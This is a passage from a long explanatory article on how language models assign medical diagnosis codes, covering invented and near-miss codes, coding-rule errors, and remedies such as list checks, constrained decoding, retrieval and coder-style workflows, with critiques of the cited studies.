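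The test was small and rough. Scores of 0.3636 and 0.4545 equal 4/11 and 5/11, which suggests that it had only about eleven fake codes. The paper's sample question also treats A12.01 as real, although ICD-10-CM has no category A12, and the paper describes W56.01 as "struck by sea lion" when that code is for a dolphin bite. Newer models have since replaced all eight models tested, so the percentages are out of date.

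### Invented identifiers in 2026

In Born and colleagues' study of SNOMED CT, the problem persisted in Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Without a search tool, up to 19% of the identifiers the models wrote did not exist, and the share is higher if each distinct identifier is counted only once. Counted that way, 18% to 54% of the identifiers broke the formatting rules, so no release of SNOMED CT could contain them.

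In most of the test settings, more than 99% of the invalid SNOMED CT identifiers had the wrong check digit. This is the last digit of the identifier, calculated from the digits before it so that software can catch typing errors. A number made up at random would have the right check digit only about one time in ten, so these errors don't point to a separate weakness in arithmetic.

Some of the wrong identifiers were real entries. Between 3% and 5% of the distinct identifiers were retired, and others belonged to additions to SNOMED CT made by the British National Health Service or Kaiser Permanente, an American health company. GPT-5.2 sometimes answered with codes from LOINC, a standard list of laboratory tests, and a few of those were correct for the text.

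In Lee and Lindsey's test, the stronger models mostly failed on uncommon codes, but rarity seems to explain less in Born and colleagues' study. They found almost no correlation (-0.04) between how often a concept appears in 100,000 discharge summaries and how often the models invented an identifier for it. The phrases that caused the most trouble were abbreviations for routine blood tests, such as MCV, the average size of red blood cells. This doesn't rule out rarity as a cause, because discharge summaries contain the words and not the identifiers. The identifier for a test that hospitals order every day may hardly ever appear in the text a model learns from.

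The risk of an invented identifier also rose with depth in the SNOMED CT hierarchy, where deeper concepts are more specific. This relationship is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is weak. The average correlation was 0.09, so depth accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

Some of these errors should also occur with ICD-10-CM, particularly the use of retired codes, the mixing of national editions and the invention of codes that look right. The error rates should not carry over, because ICD-10-CM codes are shorter and their characters carry meaning, which lets a model get part of a code right by following the pattern.

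The larger difference is that ICD-10-CM has no check digit. A single wrong digit in a SNOMED CT identifier always fails the check and gives an identifier that cannot exist, whereas a single wrong character in an ICD-10-CM code often gives a near miss, which is another real code, such as M25.562 instead of M25.561. A low rate of non-existent ICD-10-CM codes can therefore hide many memory errors, and *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* finds that near misses cluster at the last levels of the hierarchy. Even when the wrong code does not exist, as with M25.564, the error can be found only by checking the official list, not by calculation.

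The same paper has evidence that models choose less accurately when they see the codes alongside their descriptions. In one test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a note and a set of closely related codes that always included the right one. It chose correctly 88.3% of the time when it saw only the descriptions, 82.5% when it saw only the codes, and 82.1% when it saw both.

### Errors of judgment

Perfect recall would still leave the decisions about what to report. Consider this invented note from a clinic visit:

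> 68-year-old woman, acute cough and fever for 3 days, no chest pain. T2DM on long-term insulin. CKD stage 3a. Hx breast ca, excised 2015, no treatment since, no recurrence. Chest X-ray ordered in view of cancer history, r/o pneumonia. Continue insulin, repeat kidney tests.

T2DM means type 2 diabetes, CKD means chronic kidney disease, "hx" means "history of", and "r/o" means "rule out". Each mistake in the table below is either a real code used wrongly or a missing code.

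| Words in the note | Easy mistake | Correct coding for this visit |
|---|---|---|
| acute cough and fever | omitted, because pneumonia would explain them | R05.1 and R50.9 |
| no chest pain | R07.9 (chest pain) | no code |
| r/o pneumonia | J18.9 (pneumonia) | no code |
| T2DM, CKD stage 3a | E11.9 (diabetes without complications) and N18.31 | E11.22 (diabetes with diabetic kidney disease) and N18.31 |
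| long-term insulin | no code | Z79.4 |
| hx breast ca, excised 2015 | C50.919 (breast cancer) | Z85.3 (personal history of breast cancer) |

The simplest mistake is coding a symptom that the note rules out. If the note says "no chest pain," a model that matches phrases to codes and ignores the "no" will add R07.9 (chest pain, unspecified).

Whether the coder reports pneumonia depends on where the patient is treated. At a clinic, "r/o pneumonia" gets no code, like the man's possible gout, and the coder reports the cough and fever instead. If the woman had been admitted to hospital and her doctor still wrote "probable pneumonia" at discharge, the coder would follow the CMS and NCHS rules, treat the pneumonia as established and report J18.9. The coder would then leave out the cough and fever, as with knee pain when osteoarthritis is confirmed. The hospital rule covers short-term, acute, long-term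 care and psychiatric hospitals. A model that receives only the text of a note may lack the information needed to choose the right rule.

An outpatient coder does not report a condition that no longer exists after treatment, but may add a history code (Z80 to Z87) if the old condition affects current care, as it does here by prompting the X-ray. For cancer, the coder reports the disease itself while surgery, radiation or chemotherapy still targets the original site, even after a surgeon has removed the tumor. Once treatment is over and no sign of the disease remains, the coder uses a Z85 code instead. "Breast ca, excised" can therefore lead to either code, and the coder needs the words "no treatment since" to choose between them. Hospital discharge summaries often list old problems that have no bearing on the stay. Under the Guidelines, coders leave these out unless the hospital's own policy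 requires them, so the correct codes can differ between two hospitals with identical notes.

The diabetes entry must be coded E11.22 even though the clinician did not write that diabetes caused the kidney disease. The Index links the two conditions by the word "with", so the coder must presume the connection. HIA's *Chronic Kidney Disease*, a guide from a coding company, cites the Tabular List's instruction to add a code for the stage, here N18.31, and notes that E11.22 is enough on its own when the record gives no stage. Vero, a software vendor that reproduces the US list, shows the matching instruction at N18 to put the diabetes code first. Z79.4 records the long-term insulin and would be wrong if a hospital had given insulin only for a few days to control her blood sugar.

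Published error analyses describe the same mistakes. Simmons and colleagues found that GPT-4 coded unconfirmed diagnoses. In *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, models coded suspected conditions for outpatients, and one coded difficulty walking (R26.2) as well as the displaced spinal disc that explained it. Another model mistook an ordinary hemoglobin result for hemoglobin A1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, and gave the patient a diabetes code. The paper does not report how common such misreadings are. It attributes the wider pattern of errors to coding rules that language models are not explicitly trained to follow.

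Some apparent errors come from missing information. *LearnActCoder* (2026) analyzes 1,028 mismatches between a coding agent's output and the hospital's ICD-9 and CPT codes in MIMIC-III. It assigns 68.2% of them to four types: too many codes, too few, the wrong type of code, or the wrong level of detail. But some of the codes the agent missed were for past conditions, or for conditions documented elsewhere in the patient's chart. The agent had only one note, so better judgment would not have helped it find these codes.

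### Does reasoning step by step help?

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, which might improve judgment more than memory. *Evaluating Hierarchical Clinical Document Classification Using Reasoning-Based LLMs* (Mustafa, Naseem and Rahimi Azghadi, 2025) compared five reasoning models with six others on 1,500 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries. It scored each answer at three levels of the code hierarchy, so a model could earn credit for the right category even if the full code was wrong. The table gives each group's average F1 score, calculated from the paper's scores for the individual models.

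| Level scored | All diagnoses, reasoning models | All diagnoses, other models | Main diagnosis, reasoning models | Main diagnosis, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three characters (I25) | 25.6% | 21.6% | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Four characters (I25.4) | 15.6% | 11.3% | 9.4% | 4.9% |
| Five characters (I25.42) | 11.2% | 8.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |

The reasoning models scored about four points higher than the other models at the first two levels and about two points higher at the last. According to the paper's text, the other models were slightly ahead on the main diagnosis at five characters, but its table of scores contradicts this. Both groups lost more than half their score between three characters and five. That fits the idea that reasoning can help a model decide on a condition but cannot supply digits the model never learned.

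The comparison is too loose to establish whether reasoning improves coding accuracy. The reasoning and ordinary groups contain different models, and the spread of scores within each group is wider than the gap between them. Among the reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 39.1% on all diagnoses at three characters, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 13.8%, the lowest of all eleven models. Even the most closely matched pairs gave conflicting results, as DeepSeek's reasoning model beat its ordinary one, but Google's ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash beat the "Thinking" version.

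Mustafa and colleagues gave the models a list of medical terms that a program had extracted from each summary, rather than the summary itself. The list showed how often each term appeared and whether the text affirmed or denied it. This would have removed most wording such as "rule out" or "no treatment since", and with it much of the information a reasoning model could have used.

*Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* tested the same models with and without step-by-step reasoning on full outpatient notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 score rose from 39.8 to 47.4 with reasoning alone and to 55.6 with reasoning and detailed coding instructions. The smaller Claude 3 Haiku fell from 41.6 to 27.0 with reasoning alone, and adding detailed instructions barely changed that score. Reasoning seems to help only models that are already strong, and to help them more when they are also given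 the coding rules.

### What a reference list can fix

The direct remedy for memory errors is to have the model look codes up instead of recalling them. A check against the official list catches M25.564, which does not exist, but does not catch M25.562 for a right knee, because that is the valid code for the left knee. To prevent the second error, the system also has to show the model the descriptions, so that it reads "pain in right knee" next to M25.561.

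*Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025) tested 33 models on the International Classification of Primary Care, a much smaller system than ICD-10. Each model received results from a search engine for codes and had to choose one. Invented codes fell to nearly zero in most models. Choosing the correct code was harder. Of the 33 models, 28 reached an F1 score above 0.8, but only ten got above 0.85.

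When Born and colleagues gave the models the five closest SNOMED CT entries for each phrase, GPT-5.2 invented no identifiers and the two Claude models invented one each. But the models' F1 scores fell from between 44% and 61% to between 19% and 23%. The test doesn't show whether the models chose badly or the search left the right entry out of the five.

Checking against a code list would not catch the errors in coding the woman with the cough. J18.9, C50.919, E11.9 and R07.9 are all valid codes with accurate descriptions, so a system that chose them from the official list would be as wrong as one that wrote them from memory.

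## Does restricting a model to valid codes stop the errors?

Developers can restrict a language model to the official code list in three ways. A program can check each code after the model writes it, block invalid codes while the model is writing, or search the list first and have the model choose from the results. Each method can reduce non-existent codes to zero or close to zero, but none ensures that the medical record supports the code.

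### Checking codes after the model writes them

CMS publishes the complete ICD-10-CM codes as a file. A program that checks a model's output against it needs four steps:

1. Load the list that applied on the date of the visit.
2. Put each of the model's codes in the same format as the list, for example with or without the dot.
3. Look up each code.
4. Keep the codes that are on the list and reject the others.

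The date matters because codes such as Z68.1 expire. The list should also leave out headings, or the check will let M25.56 through.

For the man with the sore knee, the model wrote G20.A1, F02.80, I10, M10.9 and M25.564. The check rejects only M25.564. If the program deletes it, three of the remaining four codes are correct, so precision rises from 0.6 to 0.75. Recall stays at 0.6 because the knee pain still has no code.

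A program that instead replaced the rejected code, M25.564, with the nearest valid one would have to pick arbitrarily among M25.561, M25.562 and M25.569, which each differ from it by one character.

| What the program does with M25.564 | Precision | Recall | F1 | Non-existent codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it in | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 20% |
| Deletes it | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0% |
| Replaces it with M25.561 (right knee) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0% |
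| Replaces it with M25.562 (left knee) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0% |

In the last row, the scores are the same as if the program had done nothing, but the error is harder to find because billing software accepts M25.562. It is safer to send a rejected code back to the model with the reason, or to a coding specialist.

Yu's Hybrid-Code v2 adds four more checks to this one. A medical language model called BioMistral-7B and a stored table of terms and codes propose candidates, and the system assigns a candidate only if it passes all five:

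- Format: the code is in the official codebook.
- Evidence: the note contains text that supports the code.
- Negation: the note does not deny the condition with words such as "no", "ruled out" or "negative for".
- Time: the patient has the condition now, not only in the past.
- Exclusion: no Excludes1 note forbids the combination.

Yu proves that the system never assigns a non-existent code by noting that every assigned code has passed the format check, which only codes in the codebook pass. The proof does not depend on the other four checks. Yu built the evidence, negation and time checks from similarity scores and phrase patterns, and does not guarantee that they work.

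Yu reports that Hybrid-Code produced no non-existent codes on 5,000 MIMIC-III notes. GPT-4's rate was 9% at its most predictable setting and 18% at a more random one. The abstract gives Hybrid-Code's precision as 92%, but the results table gives 88% for Hybrid-Code and 92% for GPT-4.

Other figures in the paper contradict each other. When Yu switched off only the negation check, 8% of the codes did not exist, although the format check was still running and should have removed them all. At its more random setting, GPT-4 had a precision of 90%, so at most 10% of its codes could be wrong, yet 18% supposedly did not exist. The system's table covered only 1,500 codes. Yu, the sole author, works for the vendor Zyter|TruCare. The proof is sound, but the accuracy figures need an independent test.

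Even if the checks worked as described, they would miss some errors from the earlier examples. The man's note mentions gout, and "possible" is not among the negation phrases that Yu lists, so M10.9 would probably pass. Yu also acknowledges that the system does not handle combination codes, so it would have no rule for replacing E11.9 with E11.22 for the woman with diabetes and kidney disease.

### Blocking invalid codes while the model writes

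Constrained decoding stops the model from writing an invalid code in the first place. The program stores the code list as a prefix tree, or trie, in which codes that start the same way share a branch. M25.561, M25.562 and M25.569 share the path M25.56 and separate only at the last character. There is no path to M25.564. The model then writes a code in these steps:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.
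2. The program finds the tokens that continue a path in the tree from the current position.
3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero. In practice, as *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) explains, software does this by setting the logarithm of the probability to minus infinity.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1 again.
5. It selects a token, moves down the tree and repeats the process until it reaches the end of a complete code.

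The rescaling follows a simple formula:

new probability of an allowed token = old probability ÷ sum of the old probabilities of all allowed tokens

Suppose the model has written M25.56 and gives the next digit a 50% chance of being 4, 30% of being 1, 15% of being 2 and 5% of being 9. Blocking the 4, which would make an invalid code, and rescaling the rest raises the 1 to 60%, the 2 to 30% and the 9 to 10%. The most likely result is M25.561, which is correct. If the model had given 30% to the 2 and 15% to the 1, the same procedure would favor M25.562, the code for the left knee, and the tree could not correct the error because it contains no information about which knee hurts.

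Blocking invalid codes can also change which valid codes the model prefers. In this invented case, the model has a 60% probability of starting with M25.50 and a 40% probability of starting with M25.56. M25.50 (pain in an unspecified joint) is already complete, but the model nearly always adds a 1, producing M25.501, which does not exist.

| Code | Writing freely | Constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|
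| M25.501 (does not exist) | 57% | 0% |
| M25.50 (unspecified joint) | 3% | 60% |
| M25.561 (right knee) | 36% | 36% |
| M25.562 (left knee) | 4% | 4% |

When the model writes freely, it is twelve times as likely to produce M25.561 as M25.50. Under constrained decoding it usually produces M25.50, because it has already written the start of that code when the program blocks the ending it would otherwise have added. Discarding invalid answers and asking again would give M25.561 about 84% of the time. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025) treats this bias as one of the two main problems with constrained decoding, along with speed.

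The speed problem arises because the tree consists of single characters, while a token can cover several, so the program has to find which of the model's many thousands of tokens fit at each position. Xu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, do this in advance. Their program searches for all tokens at the same time in one pass through the tree and stores the allowed tokens for each position. For a list of 100,000 entries, this preparation took 67 milliseconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for XGrammar, a widely used general tool.

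Xu and Bouyarmane's fast decoding system guarantees that every answer is a real code, but its accuracy was 0% on the full 2026 ICD-10-CM list of 74,719 codes. Accuracy was also 0% when a model wrote freely and a program then matched its answer to the list. Xu and Bouyarmane attribute the failure to the model's limited ability to choose among so many codes, not to the decoding.

The method worked better on four public tests outside medicine, with 42 to 150 possible labels each. Constrained decoding gave the best accuracy in 21 of 24 combinations of model and test. It helped most when a model's answer was roughly right but did not reproduce the label exactly. On a set of banking questions, the accuracy of a small Qwen model rose from 4.8% to 24.8%, because only 6.6% of its unrestricted answers had matched any label. Stronger models gained little, and the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 fell by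 almost five points on one test. Some models did even better when they reasoned without restrictions before having to pick a valid label.

Few hospitals could apply the technique to the whole code list through a commercial model's standard features. Xu and Bouyarmane report that, as of early 2026, OpenAI's feature for restricting output accepted at most 1,000 permitted values, and Google's Gemini failed at about 120. Anthropic's time limit for preparing a list implied a maximum of a few hundred. Developers who run an open model don't face these limits. *Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction* (2026), a study of customs codes, cites a project that trained a small LLaMA model on death certificates and restricted its output to valid ICD-10 codes.

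### Choosing one level at a time

A system can also avoid the long list by asking the model to choose in stages, starting with the chapters. Singh, Torres and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Constrained Policy Learning for Extreme Clinical Code Prediction*, built the system in the July 2026 preprint on working down the code hierarchy. It works as follows:

1. A program shows the model the chapters of ICD-10-CM, and the model selects those that the discharge summary supports.
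2. The program shows the next level down for each selected chapter, and the model selects again. The program rejects any choice that was not among the options just shown.
3. When a selected entry is a complete code, the program records it. The model goes on with the remaining branches until none are left.

The paper gives the example of a patient with high cholesterol (E78.5), high blood pressure (I10) and chronic obstructive lung disease (J44.9). The model first selects the chapters for metabolic, circulatory and respiratory diseases, then narrows each chapter down to a specific code. A full record takes five to seven levels.

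Singh and colleagues used a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. Without training it scored close to zero, mainly because it did not follow the procedure, so they trained it on the correct paths for 5,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. They then tested it on 1,000 others:

| Codes to choose from | Precision | Recall | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.709 | 0.651 |
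| 15,761 | 0.565 | 0.493 | 0.527 | 0.256 |

Every code the model produced was real and complete, but on the longer list about 43% of its codes did not match the hospital's, and it missed about half of the hospital's codes. Some mismatches may be correct codes that the hospital left out, so Singh and colleagues treat the measured precision as a minimum.

The model lost codes at every level. It found about 80% of the right chapters but only 49% of the right complete codes. Skipping a chapter rules out every code below it. In one test case, the model correctly coded a patient's high blood pressure but skipped the chapter for metabolic diseases, so it missed the hospital's code for high cholesterol. A closer reading of the discharge summary would not have helped, because it did not mention high cholesterol.

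On the long list, the system beat three older classifiers, but the comparison favors it. A classifier needs examples of each code to learn it, and Singh and colleagues retrained the classifiers on the same small sample, although more than 122,000 records were available. The list of 15,761 codes also included only those that occur in the data, about a fifth of ICD-10-CM, so the model would have many more wrong options in a real hospital.

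### Searching the list, then choosing

Retrieval supplies a short list of codes with their descriptions before the model answers. A typical system has four steps:

1. A model picks out a phrase from the note, such as "right knee pain".
2. A program turns the phrase into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It has already done the same for the description of every code.
3. It compares the phrase's vector with each description's vector and ranks the codes by similarity.
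4. It shows the model the top codes with their descriptions, and the model chooses one or, if the instructions allow it, none.

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

To get a · b, the program multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared numbers. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but suppose the vector for the phrase is (3, 4) and the vector for "Pain in right knee" is (4, 3). Then a · b is 12 + 12 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the similarity is 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. If the vector for "Gout, unspecified" is (−4, 3), its similarity to the phrase is 0.

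"Pain in right knee" and "Pain in left knee" differ by one word, so their vectors usually lie close together and a search will tend to return both. The model then has to read the descriptions and choose the correct side.

Restricting a model to valid codes removes the need to remember them, which can be a large source of error. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* tested a model that could ask a simulated clinician unlimited questions. The clinician knew the official descriptions of the correct codes but could not reveal the codes themselves. The model still had to write the codes from memory, and it scored only 44 out of 100 on F1. A system that looked up descriptions in an index did better on the same notes, which named each diagnosis explicitly.

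The largest gain comes from a very easy test. In *Large Language Models are good medical coders, if provided with tools* (2024), Keith Kwan gave GPT-3.5 the names of 100 medical conditions. The model got 6% of the codes right from memory, and all 100 right when a search system first supplied 15 candidate codes for each condition. The test contained no patient notes, so the model never had to decide whether a condition was confirmed, current or worth reporting. A journal published the work in 2026 as *Enhancing the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Medical Coding*, by Kwan, Chen and Cheung.

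Other systems change how the search works. *KREL* (2026) searches down the code hierarchy and gives each entry a score that combines its own similarity to the phrase with the score of the entry above it:

score = λ × score of the entry above + (1 − λ) × similarity to the phrase

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the higher levels count. KREL follows several branches at once and drops candidates only when it reaches complete codes. According to the paper, this finds more of the correct codes than following only the best branch at each level. It should help with conditions such as sepsis, whose codes are spread over several chapters.

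*Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation* (2026) describes a system that saves money by using a language model only when needed. A smaller trained model lists ten candidates, and the system calls the language model for about 32% of cases. The system chose the right parent code 83% of the time. Parent codes are broader than full codes, so it never had to make distinctions such as left knee or right knee.

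Two other projects show where the method might be useful. *Developing an ICD-10 Coding Assistant* (Puts, Zegers and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot tool for human coders that finds the key terms in a text and then selects codes by their descriptions. *Mapping Free-Text Emergency Department Diagnoses to ICD-10 Codes* (Hartka, Alexander and colleagues) deals with Scottish emergency departments, many of which record diagnoses only as free text. It compares the codes found by a vector search with those that three physicians chose for 90 diagnoses.

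### The 33-model test

*Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* tests only the last step, choosing a code from a list of search results. Its 437 test phrases were real searches in Brazilian Portuguese by users of a search engine for the International Classification of Primary Care. Each of the 33 models received between 10 and 200 results per phrase and could leave the answer blank if none fitted.

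A program that used no language model and always took the first search result scored an F1 of 0.804. Most models also scored above 0.8, but the best, GPT-4.5, scored 0.874, so using a language model added at most 0.07. GPT-4o scored 0.765 when it saw ten results, which was worse than taking the first one.

The best score was 0.892 even when the search results included the right code. The study estimates that a perfect search engine would raise the models' scores by about 4% at most. Most of the remaining errors therefore came from the models' choice of code rather than the search, although some were mistakes in the answer key. For "drug use", for example, the results included one code for recreational use and another for a substance abuse disorder, and the key accepted only one.

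The models also rarely left the answer blank when no result fitted. Instead, they picked a valid but wrong code, which is harder for a reviewer to notice than a blank. Longer lists of results made little difference to large models but lowered the scores of very small ones. A DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.51 with ten results and 0.13 with 100.

These scores probably overstate how well the method would work for hospital coding, because the primary care classification has only about 1,300 categories and the test used isolated phrases rather than full patient records.

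### Mount Sinai's emergency department study

Researchers at the Mount Sinai Health System, who had run the recall test on GPT-4 and other models, later tested retrieval on actual patient visits. Mount Sinai's *Adding a Lookup Step Makes AI Better at Assigning Medical Diagnosis Codes* summarizes the study, published in *NEJM AI* in September 2025. The researchers gave nine language models the physicians' notes from 500 emergency visits and asked for the main diagnosis.

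Each model first described the diagnosis in words. A search system then found the ten most similar diagnosis descriptions in a database of more than 1 million hospital records and showed the model how often each one occurred. The model then chose a description and its code. Emergency physicians and two separate AI systems judged the codes without being told whether each came from a model or from the clinician who had treated the patient.

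Models with the lookup step did better than models without it, and often better than the physicians. The announcement gives no scores and does not name the best model. AJMC's *Simple Retrieval Step Boosts AI Accuracy in Assigning ICD Codes* (2025) reports that the smaller open models did nearly as well as the large commercial ones. A hospital might therefore be able to run such a system on its own computers.

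Beating the emergency physicians whose codes were used for comparison is a limited result, because physicians are not coding specialists. Two of the judges were also AI systems, which might prefer answers written by similar models. All the patients went home from the emergency department and each needed only one code, so the study did not test secondary diagnoses, the order of codes or the special rules for hospital inpatients.

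Searching past records also has risks that searching the official list does not. The records contain the hospital's past coding mistakes, and showing the model how often a code occurs may steer it toward common codes. Earlier records will also lack codes that took effect last October and may still contain retired ones. The system would still need to check its output against the official list for the date of the visit.

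Mount Sinai said in September 2025 that its researchers were building the method into the hospital's electronic record system for a pilot. AJMC described the pilot as already under way, but neither account includes results. The method was not approved for billing at the time. The researchers suggested using it to propose codes to clinicians or to flag errors before billing, and planned to extend it to secondary diagnoses and procedures.

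### What a valid code does not guarantee

For the man with the sore knee, the three methods would deal with four possible errors as follows:

| Error | Check against the list | Constrained decoding | Retrieval, then selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| M25.564 (does not exist) | Rejects it | Makes it impossible | Does not offer it |
| M25.562 (left knee) | Accepts it | Allows it | Offers it beside the right-knee code |
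| M10.9 (gout only suspected) | Accepts it | Allows it | Probably ranks it near the top |
| E03.9 missing (hypothyroidism) | Does not notice | Does not notice | Offers it only if the system searches for the condition |

Retrieval helps with near misses, but it may make unsupported codes more likely. If the system searches for "possible gout", the closest description will be one for gout, and that code is wrong for an outpatient visit where gout is only suspected.

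Retrieval also limits accuracy, because the model cannot choose a code that the search did not return. If the right code is among the search results for 90% of phrases, and the model picks it in 90% of those cases, the system gets 81% right. A better model can raise that figure to at most 90%. Longer lists of results raise this limit, but they also give the model more wrong options.

The calculation includes only the phrases that the system searches for. If the model overlooks hypothyroidism in the man's note, the system never searches for it and the code is missing from the claim.

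A list of codes and descriptions also leaves out most of the coding rules, so a system has to consult the Official Guidelines, the Alphabetic Index and the notes in the Tabular List to follow them.

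## Does it help to give the model the coder's own reference books?

Several research groups have built systems that work through a record much as a coding specialist does, using the Alphabetic Index, the Tabular List and the Official Guidelines. The better ones assign codes more accurately than the same language models do from memory, and some do well on rare codes. But on hospital records, they miss about half of the codes in the answer key, and about half of the codes they assign are not in it.

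The earlier paper *Exploring LLM Multi-Agents for ICD Coding* (Li, Wang and Yu, 2024) divided the work among several copies of GPT-4. They played a patient, a physician, a coder, a reviewer and an adjustor who argued over a record's ICD-9 codes, with a short list of candidate codes for reference.

### The four steps of Code Like Humans

Motzfeldt and colleagues modeled Code Like Humans, also known as CodeSeeker, on the procedure that Britain's National Health Service sets out for its coders. One language model carries out four steps, with different instructions for each:

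1. Extract evidence. The model copies out the passages that might justify a code. For each passage, a search program finds the ten closest terms in the Alphabetic Index.
2. Navigate the Index. The model picks the terms that fit the passage, and each term leads to one or more candidate codes.
3. Validate the candidates. A program groups the candidates by chapter and shows them to the model with the note and the Guidelines' rules for that chapter, about three pages on average. The model keeps the codes that fit.
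4. Reconcile the list. The model receives the remaining codes with the Tabular List's notes on them, removes codes that exclude each other and puts the rest in order.

For the man with the sore knee, the passages would include "right knee" and "possible gout". The Index would lead from "pain, knee" to M25.56-, the third step would narrow this to M25.561, and the fourth would put the Parkinson's code before the dementia code. The rule against coding suspected conditions in outpatient care is in a general section of the Guidelines, not in the chapter on joint disease, so M10.9, the code for gout, could still pass the third step unless the model's instructions also include that rule.

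Because the candidates come from the Index, the system can in principle assign any of the more than 70,000 codes, including codes that appear in no training record. When the codes change each October, its operators only have to replace the reference files.

Motzfeldt and colleagues tested the system on MDACE, the charts in which professional coders marked the passages supporting each code. They compared it with PLM-ICD, a classifier that was trained on records from the same Boston hospital and scores every code on a fixed list.

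| System | Codes to choose from | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | about 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Code Like Humans, 235-billion-parameter model | about 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Code Like Humans, 70-billion-parameter model | about 1,000 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| The same 70-billion-parameter model, with the list in its prompt | about 1,000 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Code Like Humans, 70-billion-parameter model | about 70,000 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

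The four steps raised the 70-billion-parameter model's micro-F1 from 0.28 to 0.38. The largest model came close to the classifier, with a lower micro-F1 but a higher macro-F1, which weights rare and common codes equally. With the full code list, the smaller model's macro-F1 fell from 0.24 to 0.14. Motzfeldt and colleagues did not report a full-list score for the largest model. Every system in the table got the complete set of codes right for only 1% to 2% of records.

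PLM-ICD had an advantage because its training records came from the same hospital as the test records. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *From Documents to Spans*, tested both systems on the full code list, using GPT-5 in Code Like Humans. PLM-ICD again led on MDACE, with a micro-F1 of 0.55 against 0.46. On a set of outpatient notes from elsewhere, Code Like Humans scored 0.57 and PLM-ICD 0.21. PLM-ICD found 65% of the correct codes in those notes, but only one in eight of the codes it assigned was correct.

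### Where the workflow loses codes

Motzfeldt and colleagues also measured recall and precision after each step, using the largest model:

| After step | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Extract evidence | 62% | 6% |
| 2. Navigate the Index | 53% | 27% |
| 3. Validate the candidates | 47% | 34% |
| 4. Reconcile the list | 47% | 40% |

Each step removes wrong codes, and the second and third also remove right ones. The largest loss comes at the start, where the system misses 38% of the codes, and no later step recovers them.

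Many of the passages the model overlooked do not name a current disease. They include "Hx of CVA" (a past stroke), "quit smoking", "DNR" (do not resuscitate) and drug names such as warfarin. The model also tended to skip depression and anxiety. The search program did badly on injuries and their external causes, such as falls, even when the researchers gave it the passages that human coders had marked, because the wording in the notes was too different from the wording in the Index.

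Motzfeldt and colleagues conclude that no current system is ready to replace coders and that developers should build tools to assist them. Four of the six authors list an affiliation with Corti, which sells coding software. Corti's *Symphony for Medical Coding* presents the company's next coding system.

### Do the coding rules make a difference?

Motzfeldt and colleagues tested what the reference material adds by giving the model in the third step lists that mixed the right codes with similar wrong ones. They first showed only the codes, then added descriptions, then the chapter's rules. Scores rose each time, and the rules helped most when the list contained many wrong codes. The gain may be smaller in practice, because the right code may not be on the list.

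The model chose better when it could reason freely before naming a code than when constrained decoding forced it to begin with a code from the list. The gap grew with the number of wrong options. A developer who uses constrained decoding would therefore do better to apply it only to the final answer.

Gan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Medical Coding with Structured External Knowledge*, suspected that pages of raw rules are hard for a model to use. Their system, RAG-Coding, works as follows:

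1. The model reads the note and proposes codes with supporting evidence, guided by two worked examples.
2. A program retrieves the Tabular List entries for those codes, including the broader headings above them and the notes on which codes exclude or require each other. The model corrects its list.
3. The model finds the relevant sections through the Guidelines' table of contents and condenses them into a few rules for each code.
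4. The model checks each code against the note and those rules, and keeps, removes or replaces it.

For example, the model might propose R03.0 (a high blood pressure reading) for a patient with diagnosed high blood pressure. R03.0 belongs to the chapter on symptoms, but the rule that forbids it here is in the chapter on circulatory diseases. A system that checks only the chapter of the proposed code would miss the rule.

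On MDACE, with GPT-5 and the full code list, RAG-Coding reached a micro-F1 of 0.54 and a macro-F1 of 0.32, 8 points above Code Like Humans on both measures. Its micro-F1 was about the same as PLM-ICD's, with recall 11 points higher and precision 6 points lower. The better rule format may not explain the whole gain over Code Like Humans, because the two systems also find candidate codes differently.

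Gan and colleagues also had a certified coder recode the MDACE test charts under the April 2025 rules. The new diagnosis codes agreed only moderately with the old ones (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.67, where 1 means perfect agreement). RAG-Coding outscored the other systems on the new codes as well, though those codes reflect one coder's judgment.

*KREL*, the system that searches down the code hierarchy, turns some of the Tabular List's notes into hints for the model. The hints cover notes such as "code first" and "use additional code", and codes that combine two conditions. For example, one hint is to list chronic kidney disease before D63.1, the code for the anemia it causes. Of the 541 codes in the MDACE test, 30 depended on such rules. With GPT-4o, KREL found 20 of these codes and Code Like Humans found 3.

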